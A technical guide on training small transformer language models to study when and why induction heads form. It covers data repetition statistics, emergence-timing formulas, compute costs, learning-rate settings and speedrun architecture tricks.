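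Two other studies come closer to text. Edelman and colleagues (2024, as summarized by Aoyama and colleagues) trained models on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The transition probabilities kept changing, so the models couldn't memorize them. The models first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the counts of single symbols in the context, and finally used the counts of pairs, which required induction heads. But there were only two to eight symbols, so every symbol recurred constantly, and there were no fixed word pairs that the models could memorize instead of using the context.

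Bietti and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences that followed one global table of likely token pairs, except that certain trigger tokens had a partner that stayed the same within a sequence and changed between sequences. The models learned the global pairs before they formed an induction head. This task resembles text more than the others do, because in text "of the" is common everywhere, while a particular surname follows a character's first name only within one story. It is still much more regular than text, because a trigger's partner never varies within a sequence.

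### Repetition at a fixed distance

A dataset can have perfect reliability and still not produce an induction head. Suppose every training sequence is a block of six random letters repeated four times. After the first block, the next letter is always the one five places before the current letter. A one-layer model can learn to attend five places back without comparing any letters. Its loss falls just as it would with an induction head, and the difference appears only when the block length changes.

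Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out when a model takes this kind of shortcut. In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. There are ℓ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. The model can find the answer by matching the trigger, or by learning that position 9 should attend to position 5.

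Kawata and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model whose input already included the identity of the previous token, so it didn't need a previous-token head. After one training step on each weight matrix, the attention weights contain both solutions. If ℓ is always 3, the positional link is strong. If ℓ varies, each length strengthens a different positional link, while every sequence strengthens the same matching rule. The balance depends on

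R = (largest value of q/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q/ℓ over all lengths)

where q is the share of sequences with length ℓ. A single length gives R = 1. Lengths spread evenly from 3 to 8 give R = 0.27. The model learns to match when R is below a threshold that shrinks in proportion to the number of different triggers, because the matching signal is divided among them.

The proof covers only this simplified model, but three-layer transformers with MLPs, trained in the ordinary way, showed the same trend with a more gradual transition. The problem doesn't show up in training accuracy because both solutions fit the training data perfectly. Kawata and colleagues exposed it by moving the first trigger so that the two gaps were unequal.

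Data in which tokens depend on others at fixed distances can also produce attention patterns that look like part of an induction circuit. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) used sequences in which each token depended on tokens at set distances before it. One attention layer was enough for this task. Its heads all attended to the most informative distances at first, then specialized one after another. A head that always attends to the previous token is useful on its own in such data, so finding one doesn't show that an induction head uses it.

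Ordinary prose repeats text at irregular distances, so the running example is fairly safe. Data with a rigid layout, such as tables or server logs, is riskier, as are repetitions that a researcher inserts at a constant distance. GPT-2's position vectors make the shortcut of copying from a fixed distance back easy to learn.

### Repeated documents

Repetition within a context encourages induction heads to form, but training on the same documents many times can damage these heads. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of the tokens were unique, and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times.

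The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. With few repeats, a model doesn't memorize the repeated sample. With very many repeats of a tiny sample, it does, but this takes little of its capacity. In between, memorizing is possible but takes up much of the model's capacity. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform only about as well as one with 340 to 400 million. Hernandez and colleagues use rough arithmetic to explain why training leads to memorization despite this damage. Halving the model's effective size raises its loss on the unique 90% of the text from about 2.0 to 2.2 nats, but memorizing the repeated 10% brings the loss on that part to zero. The average loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats, slightly less than 2.0.

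Repeated data harmed copying far more than it harmed general prediction. The table shows the harm as a loss of effective model size when repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens and was repeated the most harmful number of times.

| What the researchers measured | Equivalent reduction in model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text | at most 1.15 times |
| Prefix-matching score | 1.47 times on average |
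| Loss on a paragraph copied 11 times | up to 3 times |

The body of the paper also gives a twofold reduction for prefix matching at the same 3%, so the middle figure is the least certain. The damage was easy to see in small models. On a passage from Harry Potter, a two-layer attention-only model trained on unique text gave "ley" a probability of 92% when completing the second "Dursley". Its counterpart trained with repeated data gave it 10%. Another two-layer model was trained on data in which half the tokens were repeats, and further copies of a paragraph did not improve its predictions. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a head storing fixed word associations had entirely replaced the induction head.

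Repetition within a document and repetition of whole documents have opposite effects on induction head formation. A surname that recurs within only one document is hard to memorize, so the model has to copy it from context. If that document appears a hundred times in the training data, the model can memorize the surname instead. Frequency and reliability don't distinguish these cases because both are measured within a single sequence.

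*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) measures burstiness by how steeply token frequencies fall off within a sequence, with a flatter curve meaning burstier text. The paper suggests that bursty sequences may help partly because they contain less unrelated text to distract the model. But it also points out that duplicated passages flatten the curve and may make the model worse. A high repetition score is therefore a reason to read some of the sequences and check for duplicated passages.

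For models of 10 to 100 million parameters, the range that includes the running example, Hernandez and colleagues found marked damage at around 1,220 repeats. They trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number won't apply exactly to a billion-token run. Still, a few duplicates are unlikely to matter at this size, though a cookie notice that appears on thousands of pages might.

### Measuring a candidate dataset

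Both statistics take a few minutes to compute and need no graphics processor.

1. Prepare the text exactly as for training, with the same tokenizer, packing and context size. Take a random sample of at least 10 million tokens, as Aoyama and colleagues did.
2. In each sequence, count the tokens and the neighboring pairs, and apply the two formulas. Leave out immediate repeats such as "very very", which an induction head isn't needed for. They are rare in prose but can swamp the result in code. In four-token samples of the Pile, the frequency is 0.08 with GPT-2's tokenizer and 0.008 with LLaMA 3's, probably because GPT-2's splits indentation into strings of identical space tokens.
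3. Average over sequences, and record the spread as well as the mean. Check the script on FineWeb at 512 tokens, where the averages should be close to 0.47 and 0.27.
4. Estimate how much of the reliability comes from common word pairs. For each repeated token, find the same token in a randomly chosen other sequence, and check whether the next token matches there too. If the match rate is nearly as high as the reliability, the context adds little that the weights couldn't store.
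5. Plot the distances between the two occurrences of each repeated pair. A tall spike at one distance is a sign that the model could rely on position.
6. Search for long passages, of 50 tokens for instance, that occur in many different sequences, and remove the extra copies.

In the running example, an average FineWeb sequence of 512 tokens contains about 240 repeated tokens and 64 repeated pairs, so one batch of 32 sequences offers roughly 2,000 opportunities to copy correctly. Hardly any sequence this long is free of repeated pairs, so the researcher can't select a repetition-free dataset, as Aoyama and colleagues did with 64-token chunks. The next best option is to rank the sequences by reliability. The spread they report suggests that reliability would average around 0.11 in the lowest tenth and around 0.42 in the highest. Collecting a billion training tokens from either group would require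 screening about ten billion.

Selection has two weaknesses. Low-reliability pages may also differ in subject and style, so the researcher should match the groups on frequency and read a sample of each. The circuit may also well form in both groups, because 0.11 is about the average for CC-100, whose text does produce induction heads. To find the point where the circuit no longer forms, the researcher also needs text generated from FineWeb's word-pair statistics, where reliability can be as low as necessary. A model trained on this text needs a control trained on generated text with high reliability, because comparing it with the FineWeb models would mix the effect of repetition with the effect of losing grammar and meaning.

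## Predicting when induction heads form

Repetition in the training text gives a model a reason to form induction heads, but the researcher also needs to know how long that will take. Aoyama and colleagues found that two settings, the batch size B and the context size C, predict most of the timing before the run starts:

steps = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The second formula is the first one multiplied by B × C, the number of tokens in a step. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Both formulas give the emergence point, where the prefix-matching score of the best head starts to rise sharply. The head keeps getting stronger for some time after that.

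In the running example, B is 32 and C is 512. Since 32^0.37 ≈ 3.6 and 512^0.62 ≈ 47.8, induction heads should start to form after about 574,000 ÷ 172 ≈ 3,300 steps, or 55 million tokens.

### Fewer steps, more tokens

With larger batches, the circuit forms in fewer steps but needs more tokens. Doubling the batch size saves 23% of the steps and uses 55% more tokens. Both measured exponents in the first formula are between 0, where the circuit would always need the same number of steps, and 1, where it would always need the same number of tokens.

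With a context size of 1,024, the formula predicts that induction heads form after 2,800 steps (46 million tokens) at a batch size of 16, and after 780 steps (407 million tokens) at a batch size of 512. The larger batch size therefore takes less than a third of the steps but almost nine times as many tokens.

Adding tokens to each step by lengthening the context makes induction heads form sooner than adding the same number through more sequences. Doubling the context length cuts the steps needed by 35% but increases the total text used by 30%. So if the number of tokens per step is fixed, induction heads should form in fewer steps with a few long sequences than with many short ones. Eight sequences of 2,048 tokens contain as much text as the running example's 32 sequences of 512, but the formula predicts emergence at about 2,350 steps instead of 3,300.

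Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads at context sizes of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95% of text chunks this short contain no repeated pair, so a head would rarely have anything to copy. Even at 32 tokens, the heads were very weak at best. Because a head with only four tokens to choose from can attend to the right one by chance, the researchers simulated random attention and counted a head only if it scored above 0.72 at a context size of 4, or above 0.16 at 16.

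### The models behind the formula

Aoyama and colleagues derived the formula from 35 models, 29 of which they trained on a billion tokens of CC-100 each. Those 29 were 15 two-layer models with 50 million parameters, seven models with 125 million and seven with 350 million. The other six were Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted three straight segments (flat, steep, flat) to the prefix-matching curve and took the first bend as the emergence point. They then fitted the formula's exponents by linear regression on the logarithms.

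The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this slightly overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts multiply the number of steps by the number of tokens per step, which is known in advance and ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate to some extent even if the formula predicted steps badly. As a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the step counts of the other seven, repeating this five times with different groups. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the held-out models.

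They also trained six of the configurations with two more seeds. The published averages are evidently base-10 logarithms, which the table converts to steps.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps from the formula | Steps measured, three seeds | Tokens measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21M |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28M |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53M |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94M |
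| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127M |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426M |

Runs with different seeds typically differed by 2 to 16%, which is less than the larger errors in the table, so chance doesn't explain those errors. Adding more tokens per step seems to help less as steps get larger. Going from a context size of 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of steps by only about a tenth, while the formula predicts a third. Going from a batch size of 128 to 512 reduced it by 16% instead of 40%. Aoyama and colleagues also noticed this flattening with batch size, and connect it to the critical batch size, beyond which extra sequences hardly improve the direction of an update. Above a batch size of 128, then, training uses much more text but the circuit forms in hardly any fewer steps.

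Fitting the formula to only these six configurations gives exponents of 0.47 and 0.59 and a constant of e^13.54. This changes the forecast for the running example from 3,300 steps to 3,800. The difference is a fair indication of how precise the forecast is.

The predicted time also depends on what the researcher measures. Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate formulas for other signs of induction, including how often the model ranks the correct token first on repeated random tokens. With their coefficients, this accuracy should start improving at about 10,600 steps, or 173 million tokens, in the running example. The head can attend to the right place long before the model's top prediction changes, so a researcher who checks only accuracy after 5,000 steps could wrongly conclude that no induction head has formed.

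### Model size and training settings

Model size had no measurable effect on when induction heads formed. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the regression, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model ten times larger might therefore form induction heads up to 26% earlier or 33% later, a small effect next to those of batch and context size. But the study included no models below 50 million parameters, and the running example has 32 million. This gap probably doesn't matter, because the study's two-layer models share the example's eight heads per layer, MLPs and GPT-2 vocabulary, and differ only in width (768 instead of 512). Applying the formula to a model with one or two million parameters would be much riskier.

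The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is a bigger worry. For all 29 models trained for the study, the rate rose to a peak of 0.0005 in the first 1% of training, then fell along a cosine curve until the end of the billion tokens. At 55 million tokens it was still close to its peak. If the researcher shortened the run to 100 million tokens and kept the same kind of schedule, the rate would have dropped by more than half by 55 million tokens, and the heads might form later than predicted.

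### When a longer context delays the circuit

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the opposite effect of context size. They trained small transformers on associative recall, which is essentially the item-and-label task of Muşat and colleagues. The time until the model reached 5% accuracy followed

time = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

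Doubling the number of pairs made the circuit take almost five times as long to appear. This fits the proof by Muşat and colleagues, in which the early gradients shrink as the list gets longer and the time to form the circuit grows with the square of the number of pairs.

Aoyama and colleagues think the two findings are compatible, because a longer context has three effects in ordinary text. Each training step contains more tokens and each sequence contains more repeated pairs, which both speed up the formation of induction heads. The right position is also harder to find among the others, which slows formation down. Only this third effect remains in associative recall, because the model answers one question per sequence however long the list is, whereas in text it learns from a prediction at every position.

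This explanation is plausible but unproven. It implies that a longer context should stop helping once the first two effects level off, which would match the small gain from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. In another set of runs, with a batch size of 128 and contexts up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the heads formed later with the longest contexts. They don't know whether this reversal is systematic or whether harder retrieval causes it. The formula is safest for contexts up to about 1,024 tokens.

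The formula omits vocabulary size, and all the models Aoyama and colleagues trained for it used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In associative recall, doubling the vocabulary made the circuit take about 1.7 times as long to form. If formation time scaled the same way for text, a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 would form induction heads about seven times sooner than one with GPT-2's, but nobody has tested this directly.

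### An outside check

*What Survives the Reset* (November 2026) allows a rough test of the formula on a different kind of model. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues trained 12-layer models with 127 million parameters on FineWeb. The models follow Meta's Llama design, with rotary position encoding and a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens. Each batch had eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that induction heads will emerge at about 38.5 million tokens.

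Their ordinary models, trained from random weights, formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens at 1.41 tokens per word. The prediction is inside this range but near its upper end. The formula is meant to predict the start of the rise, so it may be late by a factor of up to about 1.8. That is still a good result for a formula fitted to other architectures and text.

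The smaller vocabulary might explain why the heads formed a little early. But correcting the prediction for vocabulary size with the exponent from associative recall would lower it to about 16 million tokens, which is too early, so vocabulary size probably matters less in text than in that task. We can learn little about the effect of learning rate from this comparison, because the best peak learning rate Fittschen and colleagues found for 100 million words of English was also 0.0005.

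The errors in both studies suggest that induction heads in the running example will form between about step 1,800 and step 5,300. The standard schedule saves a checkpoint every 10 million tokens, or 610 steps, which is too coarse for this window. Saving every 100 steps from step 1,500 to step 5,500 adds about 40 checkpoints and 5 gigabytes of storage.

### Why the circuit forms abruptly

The prefix-matching score stays near zero for thousands of steps and then rises quickly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated this by "clamping", which means giving a model some parts of the circuit in finished form and letting it learn the rest. Unlike removing a head from a trained model, clamping shows how each part affects learning.

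In one experiment, a two-layer attention-only model saw two images of handwritten characters, each with a label, and then had to label a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model couldn't memorize them. It first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a long time before the model suddenly solved the task.

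Singh and colleagues split the circuit into five operations and clamped them in different combinations. Giving the model perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the loss curve. Giving it the whole first layer, including the copied information, shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000 but did not remove it. The curve became smooth only when the model had just one operation left to learn, either matching the current token to the right key or copying the answer to the output. They concluded that the first layer, the matching and the copying interact to cause the abrupt change. Earlier work had mostly treated the copying as easy.

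A toy calculation shows how slow progress on three parts can look like a sudden jump. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the parts, and suppose the circuit works only as well as their product. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

bc(1 − abc)

If b and c are both 0.01, a grows at a rate of about 0.0001, because improving one part hardly helps while the other two barely work. If all three start at 0.01 and grow together, they take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5 and then only 1.4 more to reach 0.9. With b and c clamped at 1, a rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in 0.7 units, with no plateau. Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with vectors in place of single numbers.

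Zucchet and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which attention and the weights that process what it retrieves speed up each other's learning once the weights have learned a little. In their associative recall models, both attention layers sharpened at the same time, so there was only one jump.

In 2026, Musat and colleagues showed that in a simplified two-layer attention model with one head per layer, training stays within a space of 28 interpretable coordinates. Training looked almost the same when they restricted it to four of these coordinates: three that make up the induction head and one that stores memorized word pairs. The model memorized the pairs before it formed the induction head, and in text, competition between the two would lengthen the plateau.

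Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied the previous-token head alone and found that it can form abruptly even without the rest of the induction circuit. They trained a single attention layer to output the token before each position. Attention stayed spread over the whole context with fewer than about 300 training sequences, and switched to the previous token with more. According to their theory, these two attention patterns are separate solutions, and extra data improves the second until it overtakes the first. Nothing measurable changes before the switch. Without the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, the previous-token pattern developed gradually.

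If that holds in language models, researchers would have no early signal that the previous-token head is about to form. But in this theory, the jump appears across separately trained models as the amount of training data increases, whereas a language model usually sees new text at every step of a single run. The theory also covers only one head in one layer, trained on a supervised task. The explanation based on interacting parts has more direct evidence, because Singh and colleagues changed the parts during training and saw the plateau shrink.

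The clamping experiments also suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads. More image classes made matching slower to learn, and more possible labels made copying slower to learn. A larger vocabulary increases both the number of items to match and the number of possible answers to copy, since the same tokens serve as both.

### Making the circuit form sooner

Clamping suggests that a model would form the circuit earlier if it started with some of the parts. Fittschen and colleagues tested this in language models. They first trained a "donor" model on up to 100 million words. They then kept only its trained layers, replaced everything tied to its vocabulary (the token tables and the tokenizer), and trained the resulting model on new English text.

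After training on 10 million words of the new text, a model that started from the best English donor's weights had 45% lower perplexity than one that started from random weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so the loss was about 0.6 nats lower. German and Turkish donors reduced perplexity by 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowing English. A donor trained on an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets formed no induction heads and reduced perplexity by only 11%.

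The advantage of the English donor was largest while it had induction heads and the ordinary model did not. To find out whether the circuit was responsible, Fittschen and colleagues transplanted pieces of the donor into a random model and trained it on 30 million words:

| What the random model received | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
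| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79% |
| Hand-built circuit | 102% |

The reverse test supports this. Giving the first layer and the six circuit heads new random weights, while keeping the rest of the donor's weights, left only 6% of the advantage.

The heads need the first layer's MLP, which the textbook circuit leaves out. A previous-token head has to attend one place back whatever the tokens are, so it needs a query and a key that hardly vary from token to token. The MLP supplies them by writing nearly the same vector at every position. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, one head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, keeping only the constant part, the head worked perfectly.

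The hand-built circuit used no copied weights. It was built by measuring a few statistics of the donor on random tokens and writing matching structure into a randomly initialized model. The model's induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. After training on 30 million words, its perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the random start. This is strong evidence that the early benefit comes from what the circuit does, and that hidden knowledge of language in the donor's weights contributes little.

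The advantage doesn't last, because the ordinary model forms its own circuit long before 300 million words. By then, the English donor was only 0.8% ahead of the ordinary model, which is within the noise. The bracket donor was slightly better, with a 3% advantage that Fittschen and colleagues don't explain. A poorly trained donor can do harm. Natural-language donors trained on just a million words made perplexity 24 to 51% worse after 10 and 30 million words of new text.

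In the running example, the main models must start from random weights because the researcher is testing whether the text alone produces the circuit. But if a model trained on low-repetition text never forms the circuit, transplanting one into it would be a useful follow-up. If the transplanted circuit survives further training on the same text, that would suggest that the text can sustain induction heads but gives too weak a signal to build them. The hand-built version relies on rotary encoding and won't work with GPT-2's position vectors, so the researcher should take the first layer and the induction heads from a model trained on unaltered FineWeb.

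## Setting the number of training tokens and the computing budget

The running example should start to form induction heads after about 55 million tokens. Nanda trained gelu-2l, which has the same depth and width, on 22 billion tokens, 400 times as many. Both lengths make sense because they serve different purposes. A researcher might stop when the circuit under study has formed, when a larger model would make better use of further computation, or when the loss has almost stopped falling.

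### When to stop

If a study is about when or why the circuit forms, training can stop soon after it does. In the running example, the heads might not emerge until step 5,300, or 87 million tokens, and the model's top predictions on repeated random tokens might not improve until about 173 million. A budget of 200 million tokens, or about 12,200 steps, covers both. If no circuit has formed by then, the run should continue to a billion tokens, because one could still form later.

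Comparing designs at equal computation requires a different stopping point. The same amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Goedecke, who tried to train the best possible model on a laptop in five minutes, prefers a million parameters and 4 million tokens to the computationally equal choice of a billion parameters and 4,000 tokens, which is only a few pages of text. A model can also be too small. With 10,000 parameters, the loss stopped falling within thirty seconds and the model produced gibberish.

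Compute-optimal training means choosing the model size and token count that give the lowest loss for the computation available. The usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Goedecke's budget, the rule gives about 450,000 parameters and 9 million tokens, although DeepMind did not derive it from models that small.

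Later estimates range from about 10 to about 40 tokens per parameter, depending on the text, the optimizer and which parameters people count. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) used 17. The exact ratio doesn't seem to matter much. On the public leaderboard for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's code for training small chat models cheaply, a "slightly overtrained" model took 3.04 hours to match GPT-2. A deeper, "slightly undertrained" model took 2.91 hours, helped by lower-precision arithmetic.

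How parameters are counted matters more in a small model. The Chinchilla rule counts all of them, which gives 640 million tokens for the running example. Counting only the 6.3 million weights in the layers would give 126 million tokens. Neither number predicts when a circuit forms. Fittschen and colleagues' 127-million-parameter models, for example, had induction heads before they had been trained on half a token per parameter.

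A compute-optimal model would still improve with more training. The loss of Anthropic's one-layer model was still falling after 34 tokens per parameter. Studies of finished weights and comparisons with released models need longer training, because the weights would otherwise still be changing substantially. Researchers can also use long runs to check whether a circuit lasts, since some of the models Chan and colleagues trained learned to copy and later went back to memorizing.

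The loss curve never becomes completely flat, so a practical test is whether doubling the number of tokens lowers the held-out loss by more than the difference between two seeds. The doubled run needs its own learning-rate schedule, because most schedules reduce the updates to almost nothing by the end, which flattens the curve even if the model could still learn a lot.

### From tokens to hours

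A simple formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the vectors passed between layers. Looking up a row in the token table takes no multiplication, so an untied input table doesn't count, and a tied table counts once, for its use at the output. The formula also leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which adds about 3% in the running example but up to 30% in the deeper models of Fittschen and colleagues, which have 2,048-token contexts.

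Turning operations into time requires a measured speed. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words, or about 141 million tokens, in roughly 40 minutes on a single A100 or L40S GPU (graphics processor). That is 1.07 × 10^17 operations in 2,400 seconds, or about 4.5 × 10^13 per second. At this speed, the running example would take:

| Tokens | Operations | Time on one GPU |
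|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.8 × 10^16 | 14 minutes |
| 640 million | 1.2 × 10^17 | 46 minutes |
| 1 billion | 1.9 × 10^17 | 71 minutes |
| 22 billion | 4.2 × 10^18 | 26 hours |

An A100 can in theory do about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so Fittschen and colleagues were using only 14% of its capacity. Larger models use much more of a chip's capacity. Vergnes's figures work out to 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second on each of eight B200s, about half of what that newer chip can do at the same precision.

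Small models use a GPU poorly because their arithmetic finishes quickly, while starting operations and moving data still take time. Each operation takes a fixed amount of time to start, however small the matrices are. By the formula, Anthropic's one-layer model would train in 38 seconds at the speed above, or about 3 milliseconds for each of its 11,933 steps. Just starting a step's operations can take longer than that. In the running example, the logits for one batch fill 3.3 gigabytes, and an A100 needs about 2 milliseconds to write them to memory once. It could do a fifth of the step's arithmetic in that time, and calculating the loss means going through the logits several times.

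The 14-minute estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Timing a few hundred steps gives a better estimate, excluding the first few, when the software is still compiling the model. Larger batches would keep the GPU busier, but the circuit would need more tokens to form. Training several seeds at once on the same GPU also keeps it busier, without increasing the number of tokens each model needs.

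Renting a recent GPU costs about $3 an hour. In January 2026, Karpathy put the price of 3.04 hours on eight H100s at about $73, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). In September, Vergnes reported paying $998 for 43 hours on eight B200s, or $2.90 per GPU-hour. Older A100s are usually cheaper. Even at $3 an hour, training the running example on 200 million tokens costs about 70 cents.

### Optimizer settings

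The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the size of each weight's update according to its recent gradients and also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). Most training scripts raise the learning rate gradually at the start (warmup), because the first gradients are unreliable, and lower it later so the weights can settle. They also scale down any gradient that is too large overall (clipping), so one unusual batch can't ruin the model.

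Small models can evidently train well with quite different settings. Fittschen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1.0. Their learning rate rose over the first 10% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Finke and colleagues trained the SimpleStories models with AdamW at a lower peak rate, 0.0001, with batches of 128 and only 100 warmup steps. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* used plain Adam without weight decay and clipped gradients at 1.5 times a running average of recent gradient norms.

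The learning rate needs the most care. Fittschen and colleagues tested several peak rates on English text, with three seeds each. The table shows the average perplexity, where lower is better.

| Training text | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M words | 1,835 | – | 1,699 | 1,537 | 1,577 |
| 10M words | 271 | 245 | 247 | 326 | 440 |
| 30M words | 106 | 94 | 124 | – | 330 |
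| 100M words | 50.4 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 168 | 261 |

At 100 million words, halving or doubling the best learning rate makes little difference, but quadrupling it makes the result far worse, so the lower rate is safer when in doubt. The table also shows that a test run of 10 million words is long enough to find the best rate for a run ten times longer. A test run of a million words is too short, because the best rate at that length is 0.002, which is far too high for the full run.

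A small learning-rate sweep can follow the procedure of Fittschen and colleagues, who started with 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, extended the range if the best rate was at either end, and then tried the rates next to the best one. One seed is enough to rule out bad rates. For the running example, five full-length runs take just over an hour. The researcher should choose the rate by held-out loss, not by how quickly induction heads form, and should repeat the two or three best rates on the low-repetition text, because a badly chosen rate might otherwise be the reason no circuit forms there.

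The running example starts with the learning-rate schedule of Aoyama and colleagues, which peaks at 0.0005 and ends at a billion tokens. At 200 million tokens, where most runs stop, the rate is still above 90% of its peak. Using this schedule keeps the conditions close to those behind the emergence formula and makes it easy to continue a run if no circuit has formed. The loss is slightly higher than a completed schedule would give, so the researcher should compare losses only between runs that stopped at the same step.

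Muon is the main alternative to AdamW. It adjusts the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once so that the update is about equally strong in every direction, whereas AdamW scales each weight separately. Muon updates the matrices in the attention heads and MLPs, and an Adam-type optimizer usually updates the token tables. Muon's learning rates are on a different scale from AdamW's. One record-setting run in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) used 0.0375 for Muon, 75 times the AdamW rate above.

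Prime Intellect, an AI company, had two AI agents tune the optimizer for a 124-million-parameter GPT model with the architecture and data fixed. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect's later *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 AI models, and the best result was 2,726 steps. The published percentages imply that the human record was about 2,600 steps by then.

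A small project can learn more from the agents' mistakes than from their records. They often tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have rejected methods that would have worked. One agent stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, which makes the final loss impossible to judge. Both agents kept adding components without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had one agent remove components one at a time and retune, the record improved by about 20 steps.

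Muon would save some steps in the running example, but it changes every update to the matrices that make up the induction circuit, so the emergence formula might no longer hold. A run costs only 70 cents, so saving steps isn't worth that risk.

### What the speed records offer

The optimizer contest is part of the NanoGPT speedrun, a larger competition to train a small GPT model to a loss of 3.28 nats on FineWeb as fast as possible on eight H100s. Training took 45 minutes in 2024 and about 3 minutes by January 2025. By late 2025 it took 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which explains many of the techniques. A year later the record was 39.9 seconds, and on October 28, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds. Since 2024, the cost of renting the GPUs for one run has fallen from about $18 to 4 cents.

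Many of the improvements don't change the architecture, so an interpretability researcher can use them freely. These include newer versions of PyTorch, faster code for individual operations, and loading the next batch of data while the GPU is working. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, also leaves the model unchanged, but it never stores the full attention pattern, so the researcher has to turn it off to measure what a head attends to. Doing most of the arithmetic in 16-bit precision is standard, and Anthropic did so, as did Fittschen and colleagues. In late 2025 the speedrun code still kept the attention and MLP weights at 32 bits, because rounding them raised the loss.

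Other techniques keep the architecture but change what the model learns from. The speedrun gives each GPU the beginnings of at least 16 different documents at every step, partly because FineWeb documents can be up to 70,000 tokens long and a single one could otherwise dominate an update. This problem is worse in the running example, where a document that long would fill more than four batches if the script read the text in order. Shuffling the 512-token sequences before training prevents this without changing the repetition within them. The speedrun also varies the batch size during training and has the model predict several tokens ahead. The running example should leave out both techniques because either could change when the circuit forms.

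A third set of techniques changes the model that the researcher would have to interpret. Several of them supply exactly what an induction circuit has to build:

| Technique | What it does | Consequence for studying induction |
|---|---|---|
| Smear module | Adds a little of the previous token's embedding to the current one | The first layer receives the previous token without needing a previous-token head |
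| Bigram hash embedding | Adds a vector looked up from the current and previous tokens together | Same as above |
| Partial key offset | Shifts part of each key by one position | One layer may be enough for induction |
| Value embeddings | Add extra token vectors to what the heads copy | Part of a head's output doesn't come from the residual stream |
| Attention gates | Multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 | The attention pattern no longer shows how much a head contributes |
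| Backout | Subtracts about half of what the earlier layers wrote just before the prediction | An early head's effect on the logits is smaller than its output suggests |
| Short attention windows | Limit most layers to recent tokens, at first the last 128 | Heads in those layers can't copy from further back |

The smear module exists because several heads in a transformer often end up attending only to the previous position, which takes a lot of computation to fetch one token. On average, the model learns to add about 7% of the previous token's embedding to the current one. This makes sense for speed, but it could remove the previous-token head that an induction study needs to observe. Attention gates similarly weaken the familiar pattern of attention to the first token. A head with nothing to copy must still attend somewhere, often to the first token, but a gate lets it switch off, so attention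 to that token drops considerably.

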